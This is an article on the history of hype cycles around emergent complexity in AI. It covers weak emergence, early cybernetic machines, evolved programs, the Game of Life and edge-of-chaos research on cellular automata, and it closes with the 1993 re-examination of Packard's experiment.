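# Hype Cycles Around Emergent Complexity in the History of AI

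## What emergence means and how a hype cycle can be recognised

Hype cycles around emergent complexity have recurred in the history of artificial intelligence (AI). Since the 1940s, researchers have built systems from many simple parts, each following a local rule, and watched the whole do things that no single part does. Grids of cells produced travelling patterns, populations of random programs improved, and simulated birds flocked. Several times, observers concluded that intelligence would emerge in the same way, without anyone designing it. Some of those expectations collapsed, but in other cases later results proved the sceptics wrong. People now have the same dispute about language models and groups of AI agents (programs, today usually built on a language model, that take actions to complete a task).

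### Weak emergence

G. H. Lewes coined the term "emergence" in 1875, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, and scientists and philosophers have used it in different senses. The sense that best fits artificial systems comes from the philosopher Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997), which considers a system of small parts, a rule for how those parts change, and some large-scale state of the whole. The state is weakly emergent if it follows from the rule and the outside conditions (in the simplest case, just the starting state), but one can derive it only by simulating the system step by step. If a formula gives the state at step one million without the intermediate steps, the state is not weakly emergent.

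Bedau's later paper *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2002) places weak emergence between a looser notion, nominal emergence, and a stricter one, strong emergence. Nominal emergence covers any property that a whole can have and its parts cannot. For example, a circle has a shape although its points have none, and that shape follows directly from the points all lying equally far from a centre. In strong emergence, the whole has causal powers that no facts about the parts explain. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and observes that its defenders kept citing the same few decades-old papers.

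Bedau's examples use an endless checkerboard whose cells are alive or dead. Under a rule he calls Spreading Life, a dead cell comes alive if any of its eight neighbours is alive, and living cells stay alive. One living cell then grows into a square, and it is easy to work out without a computer that the square will be 2,001 cells across after a thousand steps. The Game of Life, by the mathematician John Conway, has a rule hardly more complicated: a dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. When it starts from the R pentomino, five cells roughly in the shape of that letter, the pattern keeps changing and scatters debris until it settles after 1,103 steps, a number people learned by running it. Bedau can say only that nobody knows a shortcut for this pattern. But Conway proved that the Game of Life is universal, meaning that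 it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting state, so no general method can tell in advance whether an arbitrary pattern will ever settle.

Bedau's definition depends on whether there is a shortcut to working out a system's behaviour, not on whether the behaviour is surprising. If there is none, even an imaginary calculator of enormous speed would have to go through the steps. Gershenson (2024), in *Complexity, Artificial Life, and Artificial Intelligence*, traces much of the confusion of the 1980s and 1990s to people who called emergent properties surprising or unexpected. Emergence in that sense would depend on the observer's ignorance and disappear once somebody understood the system. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* cites the philosopher Jessica Wilson's objection that a definition like Bedau's, based on what can be derived, also describes knowledge rather than the world.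 The disagreement matters little for judging machines, because either reading requires running the system and observing what it does.

A weakly emergent system also need not be useful or intelligent. In a variant of the Game of Life that Bedau calls 2-2 Life, birth and survival both require exactly two living neighbours, and almost any starting pattern spreads into what he describes as slime, a growing and endlessly changing mess. Only a simulation yields the slime's exact state at a later step, so it is weakly emergent, just as the R pentomino's fate is. Showing that a system has emergent behaviour therefore reveals very little about what the system can do.

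### Four kinds of system

Bedau's checkerboards are cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which repeatedly updates its state by one fixed rule whose only inputs are the states of nearby cells. The grid may be a board or a single row, and the ends of the row may be joined to form a ring.

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that starts from a population of candidate solutions, often random ones, then repeatedly varies them, scores them with a fitness function and keeps the better ones. A person writes the fitness function but not the solutions. In a genetic algorithm, the candidates are strings, usually of 0s and 1s. Mutation changes the occasional symbol, and recombination joins pieces of two parents into a child.

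Artificial life is the study of life through systems built in software, hardware or chemistry. The computer scientist Christopher Langton coined the name and organised the first workshop on the subject in 1987. Evolution in these systems often has no explicit fitness score. In a model by Norman Packard that Bedau discusses, agents on a grid survive and reproduce if they find enough resources, and which strategies work keeps changing as other agents consume resources and get in the way.

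Swarm robotics applies the idea to machines. The robots in a swarm coordinate through local interaction, without a central controller, much as birds in a flock and fish in a school move together without a leader directing them.

### The majority problem

Whether local rules add up to a correct global judgement is something one can check by hand in a small case. Take a ring of eleven cells, in which the last cell is a neighbour of the first:

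1 1 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1

In a ring of eleven cells, each cell holds a 0 or a 1, and at every step it takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. The task is to turn the whole ring to 1s if most cells began as 1, and to 0s otherwise. Six cells begin as 1, so the right answer is all 1s. But the third cell, for example, is 0, with a 1 on its left and a 0 on its right, so it stays 0. Every other cell also has at least one neighbour with the same value, which makes a majority of two out of three, so no cell ever changes and local voting never finds the overall majority.

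The rule still fails when each cell's state depends on more neighbours. *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* (Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, 1998) tested it with three neighbours on either side, on rings of 149, 599 and 999 cells. The measured score was zero over ten thousand random starting states, although an ordinary computer solves the same task by counting. Blocks of 1s and blocks of 0s form quickly, but the rule provides no way to choose between them where they meet.

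The failure goes beyond majority voting. *Non-trivial automata networks do exist that solve the global majority problem* (Balbi, Perrot and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1995 proof by Land and Belew that no single two-state rule solves the task on rings of every size. There are ways around this limit, but each has a drawback. *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* (Fukś, 1997) uses two rules in succession. The first is a traffic rule, under which each 1 moves one place to the right if that place holds a 0. On the ring of eleven, four steps of this rule spread out the 1s until no two 0s are adjacent and only one pair of adjacent 1s remains. Majority voting then works because the pair grows by one cell at each end per step, filling the ring with 1s after five steps. But something outside the ring has to count the steps and switch the rules, as Crutchfield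 and colleagues point out.

Balbi and his co-authors kept majority voting but changed how the cells are connected. In one of their networks, a single cell receives the state of every cell, while each of the others copies the cell before it. The well-connected cell finds the majority in one step, and the answer then travels down the line. This solves the problem perfectly, but Balbi and his co-authors do not yet know whether any family of networks can do so with a fixed limit on how many inputs each cell has. In both solutions, the designer supplied the global coordination that the local rule lacked.

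### The strong claim and the modest claim

The strong claim about such systems is that intelligence will arise from them if they are made large enough or run long enough. Lana Sinapayen, an artificial life researcher, made a version of this claim in *Introduction to Artificial Life for People who Like AI* (2019), writing that if one builds artificial life and lets it evolve, and does so correctly, "you must end up with intelligent systems". If a run produces nothing intelligent, a believer can answer that it was done incorrectly or stopped too early, so no result counts against the claim unless someone names a size or a date.

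Still, the claim deserves to be taken seriously. It seems to have come true once, since human beings arose by evolution and consist of cells that are not themselves intelligent. But that took a planet and some four billion years, and it doesn't show how much less time and material would be enough. Universality offers a second argument. If a cellular automaton can carry out any computation, and intelligence is a computation, then some starting state of the automaton would be intelligent. This is true, but it gives no reason to expect such a state to arise by itself. Crutchfield and colleagues treat the known constructions as demonstrations in principle, and note how hard it is to find a starting state that performs even a chosen ordinary computation.

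Gershenson calls it naive to think that enough computing power would let us completely model and understand intelligence or life, citing the limits that Gödel and Turing proved for formal systems. This argument looks weaker than the practical ones. The theorems show that no consistent, sufficiently strong formal system can settle every mathematical question, but not that human minds do any better. Gershenson himself grants that living things cannot change the laws of physics either.

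The modest claim is that these systems are useful as tools or models. Researchers have used cellular automata to model fluid flow, earthquakes and road traffic, and to process images. Nothing about minds follows from this. A traffic model only has to match traffic, and a search method only has to beat a baseline, meaning a simpler method or a chance result. The modest claim can hold even if the strong one fails, and much trouble has come from counting a working tool as a step towards a mind.

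### Evidence for a hype cycle

A hype cycle is a rise in attention and promises beyond what results support, followed by a decline. The phrase became famous through a chart that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, introduced in 1995. In the chart, expectations climb from a trigger to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then recover more gradually to a plateau of everyday use. Pollock and Williams (2026), in *After Hype*, interviewed Fenn, who remembered the chart as "an adopter beware type of message" when it first came out. They also note that the curve, unlike an ordinary boom and bust, includes a recovery. The chart therefore also predicts that a technology will recover after it disappoints, which is comforting to the people behind it.

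Gartner has made large claims for the chart. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, offered clients "a scorecard to separate hype from reality", and Gartner now calls it an "objective map". The evidence that technologies generally follow the curve is weak. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) tracked technologies through decades of Gartner's charts and found that perhaps a fifth went through the whole sequence. Of those that fell into the trough, about six in ten did not rise again. British railways and the internet fit the curve, but cloud computing spread without a bust, and interest in home 3D printers rose, fell and has not recovered. The column extended work by the investor Michael Mullany, whose review, Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, found that the charts' predictions had held up "not that well".

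These counts are rough too, because they depend on where Gartner placed each technology. According to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*, Gartner judges this by stock market activity, media citations and client enquiries. These measure confidence, which can rise and fall for social reasons while the technology stays much the same. A trough is also hard to recognise while it is happening. The Economist was writing in August 2024, when AI share prices had dropped by 10% in a month, but investment in AI and its use have since grown enormously.

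Showing that a cycle took place therefore requires several kinds of record. Dated promises are the most valuable because they can fail, as can pessimistic forecasts. In the 2019 essay that stated the strong claim, Sinapayen thought she saw "the first signs of the next AI winter", a period in which confidence and funding fall sharply, but no such winter came. Counts of mentions track attention, and mentions of "artificial life" have risen and fallen, but a term can also become less common because the work it described has moved to other fields. Genetic algorithms now have their own conference, and Sinapayen suspects that machine learning researchers have forgotten the link to artificial life. Funding reflects what backers believed, but it can stop for reasons unrelated to results. Only delivered results, compared with a baseline, can show that the promises exceeded what was achieved, or that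 the doubters were wrong because results kept improving while attention collapsed.

Three questions apply to every episode: what did people see, what did they infer from it, and what did an independent test show? What people see often serves as a capability signal, an observation taken as evidence of what a system can do or will soon be able to do. People move very easily from observation to inference, partly for psychological reasons. In the majority problem, small groups of cells fall into agreement almost at once, and an observer can easily infer that agreement will spread to the whole ring. The test used random starting states and counted only rings that ended entirely in the right state, and local voting scored zero. The strict scoring matters because a point for every correct cell would have given the frozen ring of eleven a score of six out of eleven.

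The research on Packard's evolving agents does rather better on the same questions. Bedau and his collaborators let each agent's mutation rate evolve along with its behaviour, and saw the rates fall until they clustered roughly between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. They inferred that selection was balancing the need to keep good strategies against the need to try new ones. In control runs where selection did not act on the mutation rates, they wandered aimlessly. When the researchers scrambled every agent's behavioural genes in the middle of a run, the rates rose sharply, then fell as the population recovered. The inference was modest, and either check could have contradicted it, but neither was independent because both came from the group promoting the explanation.

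## Lifelike machines and the first evolved programs, 1948 to 1969

Soon after the Second World War, two British researchers built electrical machines that seemed to have purposes. W. Grey Walter made small robots that steered towards lights, and W. Ross Ashby made a device that restored its own balance when disturbed. Both belonged to the Ratio Club, a London dining club for people interested in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Another member, Alan Turing, proposed evolutionary approaches to AI in the late 1940s, according to Husbands and Holland's *The Ratio Club*.

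### Walter's tortoises

Walter studied the brain's electrical rhythms at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol. He could not build a model with ten billion cells, his figure for the human brain, so he asked whether complicated behaviour might depend less on the number of cells than on the richness of their connections. By his count, a thousand elements can be connected in about 10 to the power of 300,000 ways. Letting each element either act or not act on every other gives roughly this number, because it involves about a million yes-or-no choices. Even two cells allow seven modes: neither is active, only the first is, only the second is, both are but independently, the first drives the second, the second drives the first, or each drives the other. Walter granted that many millions of patterns might be useless, which would hardly reduce the total, but having so many possible circuits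 does not make a good one easier to find.

Walter tried out the idea with two robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises and showed to the press in December 1949. Each had a photocell, a touch switch under its shell, two motors, and two vacuum tubes in place of nerve cells. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* prints Walter's notes on how the circuit worked.

In the dark, one motor drove the tortoise slowly forward while the other kept turning the driving wheel and the photocell together, so it travelled in loops. When the photocell picked up a moderate light, both tubes amplified its signal in turn, which stopped the steering motor and raised the drive to full speed. The tortoise then ran in whatever direction the wheel was pointing, which was only roughly towards the light. When it strayed far enough for the photocell to lose the light, the steering started again,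 and each correction left it pointing more nearly at the light. Close to a bright light, the signal was strong enough after one tube to restart the steering, and the tortoise veered away. When the shell hit something, the touch switch fed the second tube's output back into the first, which turned the amplifier into an oscillator. The tortoise then pushed, turned and recoiled about once a second, unaffected by light, until it was clear.

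A tortoise among lightweight obstacles sometimes left them neatly against the wall, although its circuit had no part designed for tidying. Walter attributed this to simple reflexes interacting, which seems right. He made a bolder claim about the tortoise's behavior between two equal lights. Its rotating photocell detected one light before the other, so the tortoise went to one and later to the other instead of getting stuck. Walter called this free will "in the sense of unpredictability", though he also described the mechanism as deterministic.

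The tortoises became best known for their behaviour in front of a mirror. Each carried a small headlamp that showed when the steering motor was running. When the photocell picked up the lamp's reflection, the steering stopped and the lamp went out. With the light gone, the steering restarted and the lamp came back on, so the tortoise flickered and jigged. In 1950 Walter wrote that a biologist who saw an animal do this could fairly credit it with "a capacity for self-recognition". He went further in his 1953 book, *The Living Brain*. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* reproduces a passage in which he suggested that such behaviour in an animal might count as evidence of "some degree of self-awareness".

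The evidence for the dance is poor. In the photograph that Holland examined, Elsie carries a lit candle so that a long exposure would record its path. The candle was far brighter than the headlamp and, unlike the headlamp, did not go out when the steering stopped. Holland thinks Elsie was more likely approaching the candle's reflection, bumping into the mirror and backing off. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* reports a second-hand account, heard in Bristol in 2009, that people with replica tortoises could not reproduce the dance satisfactorily.

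Even a perfect dance would not have shown self-recognition. Walter argued that the pattern appeared always and only when a tortoise responded to its own reflection. But if an assistant had held up a second lamp and switched it on and off in time with the headlamp, the photocell would have received the same signal and the tortoise would have danced in the same way without a reflection.

The press was less cautious, and one newspaper promised toys that "feed themselves, sleep, think, walk", and climb stairs. Feeding meant entering a hutch that held a lamp and a battery charger. As the battery ran down, the amplifiers weakened, so the lamp should have stopped repelling the tortoise and drawn it inside. Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever worked, and Walter himself wrote that most tortoises, left alone, "would perish by the wayside". Part of the BBC's newsreel runs at double speed,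 and someone had almost certainly disabled Elsie's steering for the final run into the hutch. Holland still credits the tortoises with the first use of emergence in robotics. That more modest claim is well supported, since two tubes did produce varied behaviour that Walter had not listed in advance.

### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby, a psychiatrist, finished his machine on 16 March 1948 at a mental hospital near Gloucester. He and his assistant built it from four surplus bomb control units. "After all the trouble, it works," he wrote in his journal, which his daughter Jill Ashby quotes in *Biography*.

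According to *The Thinking Machine* (Haug, 2016), each of the four units had a vane that swung in a trough of water, and the vane's position determined the current the unit sent to the others. A unit whose vane was in the middle sent none. Pushing one vane made all four swing. Each unit also fed current back to its own vane, and while the swinging continued, the machine kept changing these feedback settings according to a table of random values until it reached a combination that brought all the vanes to rest. Ashby took this return to balance as equivalent to the brain's capacity for learning, and as a demonstration that random changes can produce something that looks purposeful.

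The homeostat recovered its balance without anyone telling it how. But nothing in the procedure shortens the next search, as learning would be expected to do. The method also scales badly. If each unit had ten possible settings and only one combination of all four were stable, the machine would have up to 10,000 combinations to try. With twenty units there would be 10 to the power of 20, and trying them all at one a second would take about three trillion years.

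Newspapers called the homeostat "the Robot Brain" (British Library, 2016), and in January 1949 Time magazine described it as "the closest thing to a synthetic brain so far designed by man". When Ashby presented it to specialists in 1952 at one of the Macy conferences, the main American meetings on cybernetics, they reacted as if he had performed a conjuring trick, because they did not believe that undirected random changes could support learning. Their doubts about the machine were misplaced, since its four units did adapt, but they had good reason to doubt that the method could explain a brain.

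### A proof about reproduction

The mathematician John von Neumann asked in the 1940s whether a machine could build another as complicated as itself. Complete instructions for doing so would seem to need a description of the instructions, then a description of that description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann avoided this with a cellular automaton in which each cell has one of 29 states. A large pattern of cells forms a construction machine with a tape attached. The machine first follows the instructions on the tape to build a second machine in an empty part of the grid. It then copies the tape without interpreting it and attaches the copy to the new machine. The tape therefore needs to describe only the machine and not itself, so there is no endless series of descriptions.

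Bedau's encyclopedia entry *Artificial Life* calls this the first artificial life model and notes that it is also universal. *The past, present, and future of artificial life* reports that von Neumann also wanted open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new adaptations instead of levelling off. His design allows inherited change, because offspring receive any alteration to the tape, but it doesn't show that such changes would produce new adaptations. The result about reproduction is a proof by construction, so it doesn't depend on how lifelike the pattern looks to anyone. The result doesn't concern intelligence, and von Neumann designed every working part himself.

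### Barricelli's numerical organisms

The mathematical biologist Nils Aall Barricelli wanted replicators that nobody had designed. On the night of 3 March 1953, he filled the memory of the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton with random numbers drawn from shuffled playing cards, as Dyson recounts in *Barricelli's Universe*.

His world was a row of 512 cells, each empty or holding a whole number. In every generation, each number moves by its own value, to the right if positive and to the left if negative. If a different number occupied the destination in the previous generation, the moving number also leaves a second copy, displaced from its old position by the value of that other number. For example, if cell 2 holds a 3 and cell 5 holds a -1, the 3 moves to cell 5 and leaves a second 3 in cell 1, one cell to the left of where it started. The -1 moves to cell 4. Without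 the -1, the 3 would have moved but not copied itself. When two different numbers land in the same cell, a further rule either leaves the cell empty or puts a new number there, which serves as a mutation.

Barricelli made numbers depend on one another because he thought Darwinian selection needs a further principle to get started. *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962) first describes numbers that only copy themselves and mutate. Selection favours some over others, but they never become more than single numbers. A partnership of many elements can vary far more, since *n* genes with two forms each can make 2ⁿ varieties. The further principle he proposed was symbiosis, in which separate replicators join into one organism.

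The runs produced groups of numbers that reproduced as a unit. Barricelli called one group a parasite because it wasted away by itself but multiplied beside another group, which it gradually destroyed. When he deleted many of the numbers from several neighbouring groups, the remaining numbers restored the original pattern within a few generations. He warned readers that his organisms "are not living" in the usual sense.

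Because the rules allow reproduction only in the company of others, the runs cannot show that symbiosis would arise where it was optional, although nobody specified which groups would form. Barricelli himself reported that within a few hundred generations, a single primitive variety usually filled the whole row, collisions stopped producing mutations, and evolution ended. Changing the mutation rule did not prevent this. According to *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026), he found that change lasted longer when different stretches of the row followed different rules, but worlds with one uniform rule never showed open-ended evolution.

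Barricelli also had his organisms play a board game called Tac-Tix. When two of them competed for the same place, they played using strategies encoded in their numbers, and the winner reproduced. Ashford and colleagues report that play improved over the generations and think this was probably the first experiment in evolutionary computation. Improvement at a game is better evidence of ability than a resemblance to parasites, but it shows ability at only one game, and Barricelli had supplied the rules and the reward.

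### Friedberg's learning machine

At IBM, Richard Friedberg tried something closer to practical use, which was to have a computer write its own programs by trial and error. In 1958, he described a procedure that tried many programs and, for each location in the program, came to favour the instruction most often associated with success. The procedure was not quite an evolutionary algorithm, because it had no population of competing programs, but it rested on the same hope that small changes, guided by a score, would produce a working design.

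The programs had 64 instructions and ran on a very simple simulated computer. A typical task was to take two bits, work out whether both were 1, and store the answer in a given place. The machine learned some tasks of this sort, but Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, pointed out in 1961 that it took on the order of a thousand times longer than writing programs at random and testing each one.

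The reason is that most single changes to a program leave its score unchanged. To solve the task above, a program must fetch the bits, combine them and store the result, and one that does only two of these correctly fails as completely as one that does nothing. The search therefore has little to indicate which changes bring it closer to a solution. Random sampling at least tries something quite different each time, while a procedure that alters one instruction at a time keeps testing near-copies of the same failure. Rewarding individual instructions makes matters worse, because an instruction is useful only in combination with others, and one that contributed nothing to a success can be rewarded for being present.

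Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, revised the method and brought its performance to only slightly worse than chance. They compared it with machines that had no scoring mechanism and concluded that grading individual instructions could help. Minsky disagreed. He thought the revisions had mostly made the search take larger and more random steps, so its performance approached that of chance. He wanted to see a result better than chance before he would call it learning, which seems the right standard. The second paper's real success came from splitting a problem into parts and having the machine solve them in order, which involved no scoring of instructions.

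### Evolved predictors

Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh chose a more forgiving task in their 1966 book *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution*. They evolved finite-state machines, which have a limited number of internal states. For each symbol it received, a machine produced a prediction of the next one and either changed state or stayed in the same one. To predict the sequence 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1, a machine needs two states, because the symbol after a 0 depends on whether that 0 was the first or second of its pair.

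Mutation changed an output or a transition, or added or removed a state, and the better predictors survived. A small improvement could raise a machine's score, since predicting six symbols out of eight was better than predicting five. Friedberg's pass-or-fail tests could not register such partial progress.

Fogel and his co-authors argued that intelligent behaviour rests on predicting one's surroundings and acting on the predictions, so evolving better predictors was a route to artificial intelligence. Reviewers were hostile, and the title promised much more than small machines and short strings of symbols could deliver. No single finite-state machine can solve even the majority problem for strings of every length, because it would have to count without limit. Prediction was still a reasonable goal. Developers now train language models to predict the next piece of text, although by calculating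 small adjustments to billions of numbers rather than by random mutation.

### Why the first wave stopped

Part of the problem was that computers were too limited for anyone to find out what larger populations or longer runs would do. The Princeton machine had about five kilobytes of memory. Barricelli's 5,000 generations of 512 cells required about 2.6 million cell updates, which a laptop can now do in well under a second.

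Yet faster computers would not have fixed every problem. Barricelli's uniform worlds would have reached their dead end sooner, and a method slower than random search would have remained so. Minsky concluded that a learning system must be able to build on its earlier results and should meet problems in order of increasing difficulty. Otherwise, he thought, it would need exploration on the scale of biological evolution.

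Meanwhile, hand-designed programs were doing better. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, also from IBM, improved with practice and by 1961 could match an average human player. Samuel had considered starting from a randomly connected network that learned by reward and punishment, but judged it much more efficient to design a structure for learning specific things. In 1969, Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what a perceptron, a simple artificial neural network, could compute. Their proofs made learning from simple parts look even less promising.

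Some of the early work was neglected rather than refuted. Haug notes that cybernetics never had more than a few university departments, and Nautilus' *Meet the Father of Digital Life* describes Barricelli as having "mostly languished in obscurity" for half a century. Walter's tortoises were famous, but he published so little about their circuits that, in Holland's judgement, readers could hardly have worked out how each behaviour arose.

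## Cellular automata from the Game of Life to A New Kind of Science

Barricelli's numerical organisms had hardly any audience, but the next famous cellular automaton, the Game of Life, reached a large one at once when Martin Gardner devoted his October 1970 column in Scientific American to it. Readers could play it at home with a big checkerboard and counters. In *The Game of Life, Part I*, Gardner (1970) likened its patterns to "the rise, fall and alterations of a society of living organisms". A cell is born if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell survives if it has two or three. Each cell has only two states, compared with 29 in von Neumann's self-reproducing machine.

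Conway tried many rules before choosing the one for the Game of Life. He wanted some patterns that seemed to grow forever, but no simple proof that any of them did, and he wanted some small patterns that changed for a long time before settling. Because he chose the rule for its hard-to-predict behaviour, Life is weak evidence about how often simple rules behave this way.

### Gliders as signals

The best-known pattern in Life is the glider, which has five living cells: three in a row, a fourth directly above the right-hand end of the row, and a fifth diagonally above and to the left of the fourth. At the next step, two of the five die and two dead cells come alive. *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* (2023) describes how the original shape reappears after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. The pattern crosses the grid even though the cells stay in place and Conway's rule has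 no provision for movement.

Conway guessed that no pattern could grow without limit and offered $50 to anyone who settled the question. Before the end of 1970, Bill Gosper and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won the prize with a glider gun, a pattern that emits a new glider every 30 steps.

Glider guns make it possible to build a computer. A glider at a given place in a stream stands for 1, and a gap stands for 0. Two gliders that meet at the right angle and moment destroy each other. When a data stream A crosses the unbroken stream from a gun, each glider in A removes one of the gun's gliders and each gap lets one through, so the gun's stream now carries the opposite of A. If this reversed stream then crosses a second data stream, B, a glider in B survives only where the reversed stream has a gap, so B keeps gliders exactly where both A and B had them. The first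 crossing performs NOT, and the two together perform AND. These operations are enough to build any logic circuit.

Conway used a block, a square of four living cells that never changes by itself, as memory. The block's distance from the rest of the machine represents a number, and groups of gliders can push it further away or pull it nearer. A machine that can add one to a few such numbers, subtract one from them and test them for zero can carry out any computation, given enough time and space. Using similar methods, Conway argued in 1982 that Life contains patterns that copy themselves. Ghassaei (2020) describes a later machine that imitates one cell of Life, so a large enough array of these machines runs the Game of Life inside the Game of Life.

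A person has to aim every gun in these constructions. *Conway's "Game of Life" and the Epigenetic Principle* points out that Conway's rules begin to act only after someone, or some program, has decided where the first counters go.

### Intelligent creatures in a random grid

Elwyn Berlekamp, Conway and Richard Guy published the universality proof in their 1982 book *Winning Ways for Your Mathematical Plays*. They also thought it probable that, in a large enough grid with a random starting state, intelligent, self-reproducing animals would emerge after a long time and populate parts of the space.

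On one reading, the prediction is almost trivially safe. *Growth and Decay in Life-Like Cellular Automata* (2009) explains that an infinite random grid contains every finite pattern infinitely often. If an intelligent pattern is possible, the starting grid already contains copies of it. But "enough" then has to mean an enormous size. Gosper's gun fits in a rectangle of 36 by 9 cells, and a random rectangle of that size has about a one in 10 to the power of 97 chance of matching it exactly. Physicists usually put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10 to the power of 80. A gun could also form from other debris, which would improve the odds, but an intelligent animal would presumably need far more than 324 cells.

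Since 2015, volunteers have been recording what random starts produce. Their census, Catagolue, randomly fills a 16-by-16 square, with each cell equally likely to be alive or dead, and lets the pattern develop in an otherwise empty, unlimited grid. According to *Catagolue/Snippet* in LifeWiki, an online encyclopedia of the game, the volunteers had run at least 587 trillion starts by 2 June 2026 and counted about 7.3 quadrillion leftover objects of 553,848 types, or about twelve objects per start.

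Most types of object either never change or repeat in place, and Catagolue lists very few with more than 50 living cells. LifeWiki's *List of common oscillators* reports that three kinds account for nearly all the repeating objects that turn up. In the 2022 figures from LifeWiki's *List of natural spaceships*, the glider made up 99.8% of occurrences of travelling objects. LifeWiki's *Natural* notes that by March 2025 no starting pattern without built-in symmetry had produced Gosper's gun, the basic component of the universality proof.

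The census weakens the impression that Life drifts towards complexity by itself, since the patches tended to end up as a scatter of small, mostly motionless debris. It does not refute the 1982 prediction, though. A square of 256 cells has about 10 to the power of 77 possible starting states, so the volunteers have sampled almost none of them, and small patches that settle down in empty space are a poor substitute for a vast crowded grid. Berlekamp, Conway and Guy also did not specify a grid size or a time.

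Enthusiasts deliberately built most of the patterns that people admire in Life. In 2004 David Bell, Gabriel Nivasch and Jason Summers built the Caterpillar, a huge travelling pattern that advances 17 cells every 45 steps. Random starts often leave objects that repeat every two steps, and sometimes every three. Enthusiasts spent decades constructing objects with the missing periods and completed the set in 2023. In *What Can We Learn about Engineering & Innovation from Half a Century*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram lists clocks, wires, logic gates and patterns that generate the digits of π, and treats this effort as an unusually pure record of human invention.

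### Wolfram's classes and Langton's lambda

In the early 1980s Wolfram ran many cellular automaton rules from random starting states and compared what they typically did, rather than designing starting states for one rule. The simplest family has a single row of cells, two states, and one neighbour on each side. Three cells can hold eight combinations of 0 and 1, and a rule gives an output for each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, such rules. Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight outputs as a binary number.

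Wolfram sorted the behaviour of cellular automata into four classes. In class 1, almost every starting state leads to the same unchanging state, such as all 0s. Class 2 rules settle into fixed or repeating patterns that depend on the starting state, and class 3 rules produce apparently random behaviour. In class 4, some starting states produce complicated local structures, which may last a long time. Wolfram speculated that every class 4 rule is universal. Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, object that this speculation cannot be verified because he never defined class 4 precisely.

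Langton, the founder of the artificial life workshops, wanted a number that would predict a rule's behaviour. He chose one state as "quiescent", or resting, and defined lambda as the share of entries in the rule table that lead to any other state. If the states are 0 and 1 and 0 is quiescent, lambda is the share of outputs that are 1. In Life, a cell and its eight neighbours have 512 possible combinations of states, of which 140 lead to a living cell, so Life's lambda is about 0.27.

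Langton generated random rules at each value of lambda and ran them from random starting states. At low values, the rules on average settled quickly into a fixed state. As lambda rose, they fell into repeating patterns. They then took longer and longer to settle and produced complicated structures, and finally became chaotic. He compared the change to the melting of a solid.

Any computer has to store information and also move it so that different pieces can interact. Frozen rules store information but hardly transmit it, while in chaotic rules every signal soon degrades into noise. Rules between the two might do both, so Langton hypothesized that complex computation, including universality, was most likely near the transition. The idea became known as computation at the edge of chaos. Some researchers also proposed that natural selection pushes organisms towards the same boundary.

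Life seems to fit Langton's claim, since its lambda of 0.27 is close to the value at which William Wootters and Langton found a sharp transition, though they found it in a different class of automata, with random rules and infinitely many states. But lambda can be very misleading for a single rule. Majority voting among three cells and Wolfram's Rule 30 both have a lambda of exactly one half. Majority voting freezes almost at once, while Rule 30's output is so irregular that Wolfram used it to generate random numbers in his company's software. This pair does not contradict Langton's claim, which was about averages over larger families of rules. However, rules in those families also varied widely around the average, except at very low and very high values of lambda.

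### Packard's experiment

Langton had linked lambda to how rules look when they run, but nobody had checked it against a task that a rule could pass or fail. Packard tried this in 1988 with a genetic algorithm and the majority problem, in which a ring of cells must turn to all 1s if most cells began as 1 and to all 0s otherwise.

In Packard's version, each cell had three neighbours on either side. A cell and its neighbours have 128 possible combinations of states, so 128 bits specify a rule. Packard began with rules spread evenly over all values of lambda, scored each by the share of cells that ended in the correct state, discarded the worst, and replaced them with mutated and recombined versions of the rest. He had also measured how fast small differences spread along the row under random rules. On average they hardly spread at low and high lambda, and the transition regions lay around lambda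 values of 0.23 and 0.83.

After 100 generations, the evolved rules clustered around those two values. Packard concluded that rules capable of complex computation are most likely to be found near the transition to chaos, and that evolution moves toward that transition when a task requires such computation. The result was attractive because it joined a physical idea about phase transitions to a biological one about adaptation, and because an experiment with an actual task appeared to confirm it.

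### The 1993 re-examination

Melanie Mitchell, Peter Hraber and James Crutchfield ran the experiment again. They evolved populations of 100 rules, each a string of 128 bits, on rings of 149 cells. In every generation, they tested each rule on 300 new random rows. The share of 1s in these rows ranged evenly from none to all, and exactly half the rows had more 1s than 0s. The best 50 rules passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 50 were made by recombining and mutating rules from the whole population. They did 30 runs of 100 generations each.

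Such a search can easily favor rules that don't solve the task. When the number of steps was fixed, both Packard and Mitchell's group got rules that flipped the whole ring between all 0s and all 1s and happened to show the right answer at the last step, but would have been wrong one step later. Mitchell and her co-authors therefore varied the number of steps at random, with an average of 320.

Mitchell and colleagues got results quite unlike Packard's. They found no rules in the regions around 0.23 and 0.83. The final populations clustered at about 0.43 and 0.57, with a dip at 0.5. Of the 30 runs, 14 ended on the low side of the dip and 16 on the high side.

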